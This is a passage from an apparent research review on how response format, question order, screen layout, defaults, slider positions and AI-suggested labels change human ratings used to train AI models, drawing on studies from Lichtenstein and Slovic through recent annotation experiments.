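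In the six pairs for which the paper gives results, students chose the safer bet about half the time, but asked a higher price for the riskier bet 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals. Another 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before their final decision. They still priced the riskier bet higher in 56% of the pairs where they had chosen the safer one. Casino patrons showed the same reversals when Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in Las Vegas.

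Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people naming a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downward for the odds and the possible loss. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the prize matters less to them.

Participants in this experiment set selling prices, though, whereas labelers give ratings. Slovic and Lichtenstein had earlier found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices between bets, depended mainly on the odds. The reversal between choices and prices therefore doesn't show that a rater who prefers answer A would give B the higher rating.

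### How a choice changes the weights

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) proposed a more general account, in which the weight people give each attribute of an option depends on how they have to respond. They give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between options than when they match them. Matching means filling in a number that makes two options equally good. Slovic had found this difference in 1975 when he asked people to compare baseball players. Participants wrote down how many home runs one player needed to be as valuable as another with a different batting average. When they later chose between the two players they had made equal, they tended to pick the one with the better batting average.

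Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, found the same pattern in moral judgments. Participants stated, for example, how many male patients one medical project had to save to be as attractive as another that would save 100 female patients. Between 88% and 95% valued men and women equally. When participants later had to choose between projects they had matched, over 80% chose the project that would save women. In the first of the two studies, the instructions encouraged them to flip a coin or roll a die if the projects seemed equally attractive.

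These people may only have been using a slight preference to break a tie. That explanation is less plausible when the matched numbers differed. Someone who judged treating 150 adults to be as good as treating 100 children had already given the children extra weight, yet people in such cases still tended to choose the children.

Ratings probably fall between choosing and matching. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people favored the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when matching, with rating scales between the two. When people judged how strongly they preferred one option, the results resembled those from choices. Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale for that kind of judgment, so its results should resemble those of a two-button choice more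 than those of separate ratings.

A made-up example shows how changing the weights can reverse an order. Suppose a rater gives each dementia answer between 0 and 10 points for honesty and for kindness. Answer A, the kind lie, gets 3 for honesty and 9 for kindness. Answer B, the gentle truth, gets 7 for honesty and 3 for kindness. The rater's overall value for an answer $y$ is:

$$V_m(y) = w_m \cdot \text{honesty}(y) + (1 - w_m) \cdot \text{kindness}(y)$$

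The weight on honesty, $w_m$, depends on the response mode $m$. This rater considers honesty more important than kindness in both modes, but gives it a weight of 0.55 when rating and 0.70 when choosing.

| Format | Weight on honesty | Value of A | Value of B | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 0.55 | 5.7 | 5.2 | A, the kind lie |
| Direct choice | 0.70 | 4.8 | 5.8 | B, the gentle truth |

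The order changes when the weight on honesty passes 0.60, even though the rater's view of how honest and kind each answer is stays the same. If these values were scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, about 62% of such raters would favor A under the first set of weights and 27% under the second. A company would therefore train its model to tell the truth here if it collected only choices, but to lie if it collected only ratings.

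The format matters much less when one answer has a clear advantage. If B had scored 8 for kindness instead of 3, it would win whenever honesty had a weight above 0.20. The example also assumes that the rater cares most about honesty. For a rater who cares most about kindness, choosing between the answers should favor the lie.

### Seeing one answer or two

In the betting experiment, people saw two bets when they chose but only one when they named a price. Either the kind of response or the number of options on view could have caused the reversals. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviewed research on the effect of the number of options. It compared joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, with separate evaluation, in which they see one at a time.

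The original demonstration concerned fairness. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Blount (1992), in *Reversals of preference in allocation decisions*, asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbor over an empty lot between their houses. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbor $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw both settlements, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal one the higher rating.

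Participants chose in one condition and rated in the other, so the kind of response differed between conditions here too. Hsee had avoided that problem in a 1996 study by asking everyone to name a salary for a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a specialist language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only ten but had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, $33,200 against $31,200. People who saw only one offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced candidate and $32,700 to the one with better grades.

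Hsee and colleagues' explanation is that some attributes are harder to evaluate alone than others. Students at that university knew that 4.9 was an excellent average, but few people know whether 70 programs is a lot. Next to a candidate who has written ten, 70 looks impressive. The neighbor dispute fits the same explanation. A person can see that $600 for one neighbor and $800 for the other is unequal, but has no obvious standard for judging whether $600 is a good settlement until the $500 alternative appears.

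In that dispute, separate evaluation gave more weight to fairness and joint evaluation gave more weight to the participant's own gain, but separate ratings aren't generally more moral. A rater who reads only answer A may be struck by its warmth. If they also read B, which is gentle without deceiving anyone, they may see A's lie as unnecessary and reasonably change their verdict. But a side-by-side display can also draw attention to a difference that would hardly matter to someone who received only one of the answers. Cass Sunstein similarly argues in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that neither kind of evaluation is reliable in itself and that the right one depends on the goal.

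The distinction is also a matter of degree. Hsee and colleagues note that someone who evaluates options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. PRISM's raters scored up to four answers to the same prompt, so they could compare the answers as they rated them.

### Scores and choices for AI answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared the two formats on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of answers, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. One group of 13 rated each answer alone from 1 to 7, and another 13 saw the pairs and chose the better answer or "equal". The researchers combined several workers' judgments for each item and turned the ratings into an order, so an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4.

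Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58%, but its detailed results list that figure for the AI judge, GPT-3.5.) The 59.4% overstates the conflict because it counts "equal" as a separate verdict. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2%.

Some of the remaining conflict is ordinary disagreement between people, since different workers used each format. Bansal and colleagues checked the choice format separately by comparing one worker's verdict with the combined verdict of three others, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between the two formats under the same scoring. The comparison isn't exact, because combined verdicts should be more stable than one person's, but it suggests that switching formats wasn't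 much more disruptive than switching workers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected both ratings and comparisons from the same people. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and used 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public dataset, half from its harmlessness data. Each person rated single answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same answers in pairs, with "none" as an option.

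| Result | Different raters for each format (Bansal and colleagues) | Same raters for both formats (Dsouza and Kovatchev) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 41% | 60% |
| Tie in one format only | 45% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 12% |

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. Their results could also partly reflect inconsistency in people's answers. The same person picked opposite winners across the two formats 12% of the time, less often than two people using the same format did (14% with ratings and 19% with choices). No one repeated the task in the same format, so it isn't clear how much of the 12% the format caused. Participants in the kidney study departed from their usual answer to a hard pair about as often, even though their task hadn't changed.

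Disagreement among raters provides better evidence that the format matters. Only about a quarter of the items that produced strong disagreement in one format also did so in the other. A company that used such disagreement to find morally contested cases would therefore get a largely different list depending on the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that raters agreed with one another to a similar degree in both formats, which does not support the common belief that comparisons produce more reliable data than ratings.

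What raters do differently in each format is less clear. The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* says that people rated dense answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In the paper's example, however, the raters who compared answers favored one for its density, while those who scored it alone penalized it for the same quality. Bansal and colleagues show that the formats conflicted more when the two answers were closer in quality, which is consistent with the weighting account but also with random error.

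They also tested whether the format affects a model's behavior. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, then had each select the best of 64 answers that Alpaca had written to each of 553 new prompts. People compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people judged by choosing, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and the one trained on choices to 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the model trained on ratings raised the win rate by about 5 percentage points and the one trained on choices by about 4.3.

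Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favors the model trained with it, but their evidence comes mostly from the choice format. The choice-trained model led by 5.9 points when judged by choices, while the rating-trained model led by only 0.7 points, or about four prompts, when judged by ratings. The reward models were also trained on GPT-3.5's labels, not people's. Before training, the researchers discarded every tie from the choice data, about 47% of it, so the two models differed in more than the format of their labels. The result is still a useful warning against testing a model with the same kind of question that produced its training data, because the model may score higher for matching the format.

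Neither study shows that one format consistently favors a particular moral value. Collecting more labels would not remove that kind of shared bias. The best evidence for it comes from the hospital experiment by Erlandsson and colleagues, but they compared choosing with matching and didn't collect ratings.

### Rating values, and how many points to offer

In 1985, Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared ratings and rankings of values using data from the General Social Survey, which had asked Americans about 13 qualities that a child might have, such as honesty and obedience. Some respondents picked the most and least important qualities, while others rated every quality. The two methods put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole. They differed in how answers about one quality related to answers about another, because people who rank obedience higher have to rank something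 else lower, while people who rate can call everything very important.

This is more useful to a company that wants to know which values its raters hold on average than to one that wants to know how a particular person trades them off. Rankings force people to make trade-offs that ratings let them avoid, but rankings don't show whether the value someone put last still matters a great deal to them.

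The number of points on a scale also limits what raters can express. In 2000, Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability and validity. Results improved up to about seven points, and answers became less stable over time on scales with more than ten. Respondents liked the ten-point scale best, closely followed by the seven- and nine-point scales. They were judging service, so the best length for a moral scale could be different.

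A long rating scale doesn't do much to distinguish answers if people use only one end of it. About 80% of the answers in the study by Bansal and colleagues received more than 4 out of 7, so most ratings fell on three points and many pairs tied. Such ties may hide preferences that a direct comparison would have revealed. Stronger labels for the top of the scale might spread the ratings out, though they would also change what a 6 means.

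Schuman and Presser, who ran the "forbid" and "allow" experiments, found that explicitly offering a middle answer often increased the share of people who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, but usually had little effect on the balance between the two sides among everyone else. If moral ratings follow the same pattern, adding a midpoint would change how many raters take a side but usually not which side has more support. However, Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators showed no noticeable pull toward the middle of their five-point scale.

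Few projects have collected graded moral labels from people on a large scale. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did so for 32,212 short scenarios with images. Workers saw several scenarios for the same image and rated the moral acceptability of each from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained some models on the full order of the scenarios, others on pairs, and others on a two-way split that counted scores of 2.5 or below as unsafe.

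Models trained on the full order reproduced people's rankings best, with a Kendall's tau of 0.68, against 0.60 for pairs and 0.55 for the split. Kendall's tau is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. But models trained on pairs were slightly less likely to accept a scenario that people had rated unsafe. For one model, LLaVA-OneVision, this error rate was 40% with pairs, 45% with the full order and 63% with the split.

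All three sets of training labels came from the same 1–5 ratings, so the experiment shows what a developer loses by discarding detail after collecting it. Raters who had only a "safe" and an "unsafe" button might have set the cutoff somewhere other than 2.5.

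## Do the order and layout of questions change the labels?

Raters work through cases in batches, so their verdict on the dementia case may depend on whether the previous case involved a romance scam or a surprise party. Psychologists have studied this kind of order effect mainly with pairs of trolley problems.

### Why the first trolley case changes the second

The Switch case is the standard trolley problem, in which diverting the trolley kills one person instead of five. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. In 2008, Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues reported that 94% of participants who judged Switch first found diverting the trolley acceptable, compared with 78% of those who judged it right after Push. Acceptance of pushing was 46% in one order and 48% in the other.

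Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same one-way pattern in several earlier studies, then designed an experiment to make the effect as strong as possible. Fifty participants judged five cases in which an employee could save three rail workers by causing a stranger's death. Each case differed only slightly from the next, with Push at one end of the sequence and Switch at the other. The share of participants who leaned against diverting the train was 32% when Switch came first and 68% when it came last. Push received the same average rating in both orders, 2.16 on a scale from 1 to 6.

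These percentages are rough because each group had 25 people. In a pilot study, 20 people judged only Switch, and just 15% leaned against it. The 32% also came from people who hadn't yet judged any other case.

Wiegmann and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect runs mostly in one direction. The first is that people usually feel they need a reason to forbid something, but not to permit it. Someone who rejects pushing may settle on a rule such as "you must not kill an innocent person", which also rules out diverting the train. Someone who first approves of diverting the train needs no rule, so they have nothing to carry over to Push. Alternatively, pushing may provoke a strong emotion that keeps the verdict on Push steady and affects judgments of the cases that follow. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

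*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that question order affected professional philosophers about as much as two comparison groups, even though philosophers have often thought about these cases for years. When Push came first, 73% of the philosophers rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 54% when Switch came first.

The order also seemed to influence whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of those who saw Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Some may have chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

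The follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second ($d = 0.62$). The share of people who gave Push and Switch the same rating rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when Push did. In a variant that replaced the push with a trapdoor, the share rose from 46% to 70%.

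Expertise didn't reduce the order effect. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, changing the order raised the share giving equal ratings from 26% to 56%, although the difference between the size of their order effect and that of other philosophers could be due to chance. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion showed order effects at least as large as those who didn't. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and made them wait 15 seconds before answering each question. They took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

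The effect on principles did not reappear. This time 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 62% did after the other order. Only 66 philosophers took the version closest to the 2012 study, too few to show whether the earlier result was due to chance. There is therefore much stronger evidence that order changes verdicts on particular cases than that it changes general principles, which is somewhat reassuring for people who write rater guidelines.

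The larger sample also showed a small effect in the opposite direction. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came after Switch ($d = 0.18$), a difference that Wiegmann and colleagues were unlikely to detect with 25 people per group.

An order effect isn't necessarily a mistake, because people can learn something from the first case, as the philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out. Someone who has just rejected pushing may notice that diverting the trolley also kills an innocent person. Schwitzgebel replies that experts are unlikely to learn much about such familiar cases in a few minutes. Either way, the label is a problem for AI training because the stored record doesn't include the previous item. A reward model would learn from the harsher verdict as if it concerned Switch alone.

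### Tweets that look milder after worse ones

In the trolley studies, people's second verdict moves toward their first, but an experiment on labels for AI found the reverse. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) studied how people classify tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The team's slides, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), report that 1,007 people labeled the same 20 tweets. Raters called a middle group of tweets hateful 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, but 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones.

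Psychologists call this a contrast effect. The difference may arise because people who judge a dilemma look for a rule and then feel bound by it, while people who quickly sort tweets compare each one with what they have just read. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) analyzed three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence of both patterns, with a label or score sometimes moving toward the previous one and sometimes away from it. A company therefore can't assume that a scam case would make raters harsher about the dementia case, because the scam might instead make the kind lie look harmless by comparison.

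### One screen or two

Beck and colleagues also varied the layout and order of the questions about each tweet. When all three options appeared on one screen, raters labeled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive language. When the hate speech question appeared on one screen and the offensive language question on the next, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4%. With the questions in the opposite order, raters labeled 39.3% as hate speech and 33.8% as offensive language.

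The two-screen versions differed not only in question order but also in which answer let raters skip the second question. Raters could skip it by calling a tweet hateful when the hate speech question came first, or by calling it inoffensive when the offensive language question came first. Survey researchers have found that people sometimes give false answers to avoid follow-up questions. That would fit the results here, since raters found nothing wrong with about 18% of tweets when hate speech came first and 27% when offensive language did.

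Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, ran a larger experiment without these shortcuts. They use the title phrase to mean that how people collect labels affects both the labels and the models trained on them. They recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labeled up to 50 tweets as containing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. In each layout, three people judged each of the same 3,000 tweets, which left 44,900 judgments after the researchers removed two raters' corrupted data.

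For each kind of content, the researchers then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each layout. They used BERT, a small language model, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing. The table gives each classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Layout | Labeled hate speech | Labeled offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive |
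|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 68.1% | 80.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 79.7% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 69.6% | 79.4% |

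The single screen produced the fewest hate-speech and offensive-language labels. Raters who judged the whole batch for hate speech before starting on offensive language applied the hate-speech label a quarter more often than raters using the single screen. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) calculate a standard deviation across the five layouts of 2.7 percentage points for hate speech and 3.3 for offensive language. They also report that language models' labels for the same tweets varied more when the task design changed.

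Swapping only the order of the two questions about each tweet had little effect, changing the share of hate-speech labels by 1.4 percentage points and the share of offensive-language labels by 0.3. In the 2022 experiment, the swap had changed the hate-speech share by 7.3 points. The studies used different tweets, but the comparison suggests that the chance to skip a question mattered more than the order. The 1.4-point difference may itself be partly due to chance. Kern and colleagues report a test statistic of $t = 5.93$ for it, but a simple comparison of the two percentages gives about 2, before accounting for the fact that each rater supplied dozens of labels.

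### What the trained models learned

The accuracy figures give little evidence of a large effect. Models trained on labels from the best and worst layouts differed by 3 points for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech. Models also did no better on test labels from their own layout than on labels from other layouts. If the labels from each layout had reflected a distinct idea of hate speech, a model trained on them should have been most accurate on test labels from the same layout.

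Kern and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked the tweets, using a score called ROC-AUC. For offensive language, this is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen offensive tweet higher than a randomly chosen inoffensive one. The score ranged only from 84.6% to 86.6% for offensive language and from 79.4% to 80.6% for hate speech. The layouts therefore seem to have changed how bad a tweet had to be to get a label more than they changed which tweets looked worst. A change in that threshold still matters if a platform deletes everything its classifier flags. It matters less for a reward model that learns from comparisons, because shifting every answer's score equally doesn't change which answer scores higher.

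Comparing the models' predictions with one another gives clearer evidence. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On offensive language, the four models trained on two-question layouts agreed closely with one another (alphas of 0.86 to 0.90) but less with the model trained on single-screen labels (0.68 to 0.75).

Models trained on different people's labels will disagree somewhat even when the layout is the same. Kern and colleagues didn't measure this by training two models on separate groups of raters who had used the same layout, but the four two-question layouts can serve as a rough substitute. The models trained on labels from those layouts also learned from different people, yet they agreed much better with one another than with the single-screen model. The single screen therefore probably changed what the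 model learned about offensive language.

For hate speech, the alphas ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, and the single-screen model didn't stand out. The predictions therefore aren't strong evidence that the layout mattered more than the particular raters, even though the share of hate-speech labels varied by nearly seven percentage points.

The layout used to collect the test labels also affected the models' scores. Every model for offensive language tended to score worse on labels from the single screen, while the models for hate speech scored best on them. A company that tests its models with only one layout could mistake an effect of that layout for a strength or weakness of the models.

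Unlike most research on interfaces, this experiment follows a change in the screen through to a model's predictions. But the models were small classifiers, not chatbots trained by RLHF, and the raters applied written definitions to tweets instead of comparing two chatbot answers. A company that asks raters whether the kind lie is deceptive and whether it is harmful also has to choose between putting the questions on one screen or two, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

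### Clicks, comparison and fatigue

Kern and colleagues could not determine why the layouts produced different labels. They suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it needs fewer clicks, and the clicks may partly explain the difference in labels. On separate screens, "yes" and "no" take the same effort. On the single screen, a second label takes an extra click, so a rater in a hurry may choose one and move on. The hate-speech button came first, so hurried raters should have chosen it often, but this layout produced the fewest hate-speech labels.

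Seeing both labels together may instead have made raters focus on the difference between them. A rater who sees "hate speech" beside "offensive language" may decide that a tweet is only offensive, and a question about hate speech alone doesn't offer that milder label. This would explain the low share of hate-speech labels, but not the low share of offensive-language labels. Both explanations may be partly right.

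Fatigue could explain the differences between the layouts in which raters went through the batch twice. Each label was less common when raters applied it on the second pass. The share of offensive-language labels was 59.0% on the first pass and 54.4% on the second, while the share of hate-speech labels was 33.5% on the first and 31.8% on the second. Another possible cause is that a slur seems less shocking the second time. And fatigue can't explain why raters applied the hate-speech label more often on a second pass through the batch than when they answered both questions about each tweet in turn.

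Later studies measured changes over time more directly. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarizes a 2024 analysis in which raters became less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was statistically significant but small. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labeled the sentiment of texts in a series of batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, while agreement between the raters fell. The researchers took this as a sign that the raters had started labeling automatically. However, only two of the three showed a consistent trend, and a batch in which one sentiment was more common would also produce longer runs.

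Tired raters may also find what they read upsetting. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one worker described leaving the computer every 30 minutes or so during hate-speech tasks, but not during other work. Another said that on some days they might choose "non-hate speech" out of annoyance at how sensitive everyone had become. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that such changes in a rater's state during a session could distort preference labels, and that the distortion could survive reward modeling. This is plausible but still needs an experiment that tests how tired raters' labels affect a trained model.

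### What randomizing can fix

Companies can deal with some of these effects easily. If raters tend to favor the answer on the right, showing each answer on the right half the time stops the bias from helping either one. The bias can still make raters' preference between the answers look weaker or stronger than it is.

This bias seems to be small among human raters. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second response 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time in data where the position was random. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation of models, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the answers swapped. People's verdicts were over 90% consistent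 on average, and they would probably have changed some of the others even without the swap.

Showing tweets in random order stops one tweet from always following the most hateful one in the batch. It also spreads the effects of fatigue evenly, because no tweet is always last. Beck generally recommends random order, but notes that it conflicts with active learning, in which a model selects the items whose labels would improve it most. For example, a model that selects borderline cases would give raters a long run of them.

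Randomizing the order doesn't remove effects that change the average. If raters apply a label less often as they tire, random order spreads the missed labels evenly across the tweets, but the total is still too low. If a batch consists mostly of extreme hate speech, ordinary insults will look mild wherever they appear. In the trolley results, Switch receives an average rating of 3.2 when people see it first and 4.2 when they see it after Push. Randomizing the order would give an average of about 3.7, which is harsher than the judgment people make before seeing Push.

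Shuffling the tweets also doesn't correct for the choice between one screen and two, because every rater sees the same layout. A company could randomly assign raters to different layouts, and Kern and colleagues recommend this kind of variation. It would show how much the labels depend on the layout and keep the training data from depending entirely on one design. But the combined labels would still depend on which layouts the company included and how many raters used each. Kern and colleagues found no layout that was clearly best, and they had no independent set of correct answers to check the labels against.

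## Do default settings and suggested answers pull judgments toward them?

The tweet experiments compared different layouts of a blank form. Other forms are partly filled in before the rater sees them, with a slider set to a position, a box ticked or a label suggested by a model. A default is the answer that is recorded if the rater changes nothing.

### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses a theory that gives three possible reasons why defaults influence choices. Keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. People may also read the default as the designer's endorsement of that option. And a default can become a reference point, so giving it up feels like a loss.

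Suppose the dementia screen opens with "A is slightly better" already selected. A tired rater might leave it there, another might take it for the company's view, and a third might ask only whether B is good enough to justify a change. Making it equally easy to keep or change the answer should help the first rater, and telling raters that the starting answer is random should help the second, but the third may need a screen with no answer selected.

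Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons, covering 73,675 people, between taking part by default and not taking part by default. The average effect was $d = 0.68$, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no outcome. That is larger than the average framing effect on moral judgments. But the results varied widely. 46 comparisons found a significant effect in the expected direction, two found one in the opposite direction, and ten found no significant effect. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

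Two trained coders judged how strongly each study's design would trigger each possible cause of the default effect. Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to carry an endorsement or set a reference point, while the effort of changing them made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against effort as a cause, because the coders had to guess what participants were thinking and few of the studies made the default hard to change.

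The average also compares two defaults that push in opposite directions, so it doesn't show how far either one moves people from the answer they would give without a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites a donation experiment that included this neutral condition, in which people had to make an active choice and 79% agreed to donate. A default of donating raised this to 82%, but a default of not donating cut it to 42%. If defaults affect labels the same way, preselecting the answer most raters would have given anyway changes few labels, while preselecting the other answer changes many.

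### Organ donation and registered consent

Organ donation is the best-known moral example. A 2003 comparison by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found consent rates in the high nineties in most countries that presume consent, and far lower rates in countries where people have to sign up. But the rates under presumed consent count everyone who never answered the question as a "yes".

*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters whether non-responses are counted as agreement. England presumes consent, but only 44% of its population has registered a decision, with 40% opting in and 4% opting out. The Dutch register covers every adult and puts people who don't respond in a separate category, "no objection". That category holds 24% of adults, while 34% actively said yes and 31% said no. Counting "no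 objection" as yes would give a 58% majority for donation, although only about a third of adults have asked to be donors.

Studies disagree about whether presumed consent increases actual donation. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed experiments, comparisons between countries and studies over time, and concluded that consent, donation and transplantation are all higher under presumed consent, though many other factors matter. Later studies that followed countries through a change in the law found less evidence of an increase. A 2024 study by Dallacker and colleagues, as summarized by the German science news service idw, found no increase in deceased donation after Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales switched to presumed consent. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* compared six countries that switched with 18 that kept an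 opt-in system, and found an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

In all six of those countries, families could at first still override presumed consent. Hospitals also need staff and equipment to carry out transplants. These later steps can weaken the effect of the register's default. A human-feedback pipeline may have no such step, so a label that a rater left in place can go straight into the training data. A company could copy the Dutch register and record whether the rater chose each label or left it unchanged.

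### Where the slider starts

Sliders make this problem hard to avoid, since the handle has to start somewhere. *Where Should I Start?* (Liu and Conrad, 2019) reports four web survey experiments, the largest with 3,744 people. On 101-point scales, significantly more people answered 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the handle started at that number. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no consistent effect. PRISM's raters used a slider with about 100 points, which adds to the suspicion that some of their scores of exactly 50 came from handles nobody moved.

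An untouched slider can also bias results away from its starting position. In *Are Sliders Too Slick for Surveys?* (Buskirk, Saunders and Michaud, 2015), 3,598 people answered 22 questions about car insurance with buttons or with sliders that started on the left, in the middle, on the right or outside the scale. The instructions told people to click the handle if they agreed with its starting position. On five-point scales, people whose slider started in the middle chose the middle answer about 85% less often than the other groups. When the slider started on the right, people left an average of seven or eight questions unanswered.

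Many of these people probably saw that the handle was already at their answer and moved on, so the software recorded nothing. Counting untouched sliders as answers will give a company too many ratings at the starting point, while discarding them will give it too few.

A slider's starting point affects answers even when nobody can submit it. *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments* (Brucks and Levav, 2025) compared sliders with buttons in ten studies with 22,722 participants. Both formats began on a placeholder that people had to leave before they could continue. People who dragged a slider still gave answers closer to the start than people who used buttons, with an average effect of $d = 0.15$. In the first study, which included moral judgments, the average answer on an eight-point scale was 4.75 with the slider and 4.95 with buttons. Starting the slider on the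 right raised answers instead of lowering them.

Brucks and Levav argue that people consider each option as they drag the handle past it, and that the extra attention makes them more likely to stop there. The effect appeared only when people dragged the handle, not when they clicked directly on a point, which supports this explanation. According to *Clicks, Drags, and Whips* (Blumberg, 2025), the participants who swiped straight to one end of the scale knew immediately that they wanted the extreme answer, so the people most open to the effect may be those still making up their minds.

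An effect of 0.15 is small, but it pushes all raters in the same direction. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for wording, it would reduce the share of raters who call a borderline answer harmful from 50% to about 44%. Randomly switching the ends of the scale cancels the bias on a slider that runs from answer A to answer B, but on a harm scale it would only mix ratings that are slightly too low with ratings that are slightly too high.

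### Labels that a model has already proposed

Companies can save money by having a model label each item and asking people to check the result. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects a subjective task. They hired 410 people to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, mostly about vaccine decisions during the pandemic. In the main experiment, five people judged each of 200 excerpts, choosing from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism".

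Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw labels from GPT-4, either as text below the excerpt, with or without a note that they came from an AI, or already highlighted among the answer options. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Full agreement among the five annotators rose from 8% of GPT-4's labels to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The source of the suggestions also mattered, since labels from another model, Llama, had a smaller overlap of 65%.

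People took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, but they also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers but did no better on the questions that checked whether they understood the task.

These changes could affect what someone concludes from the labels. Unaided annotators found people "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels people gave after seeing its suggestions.

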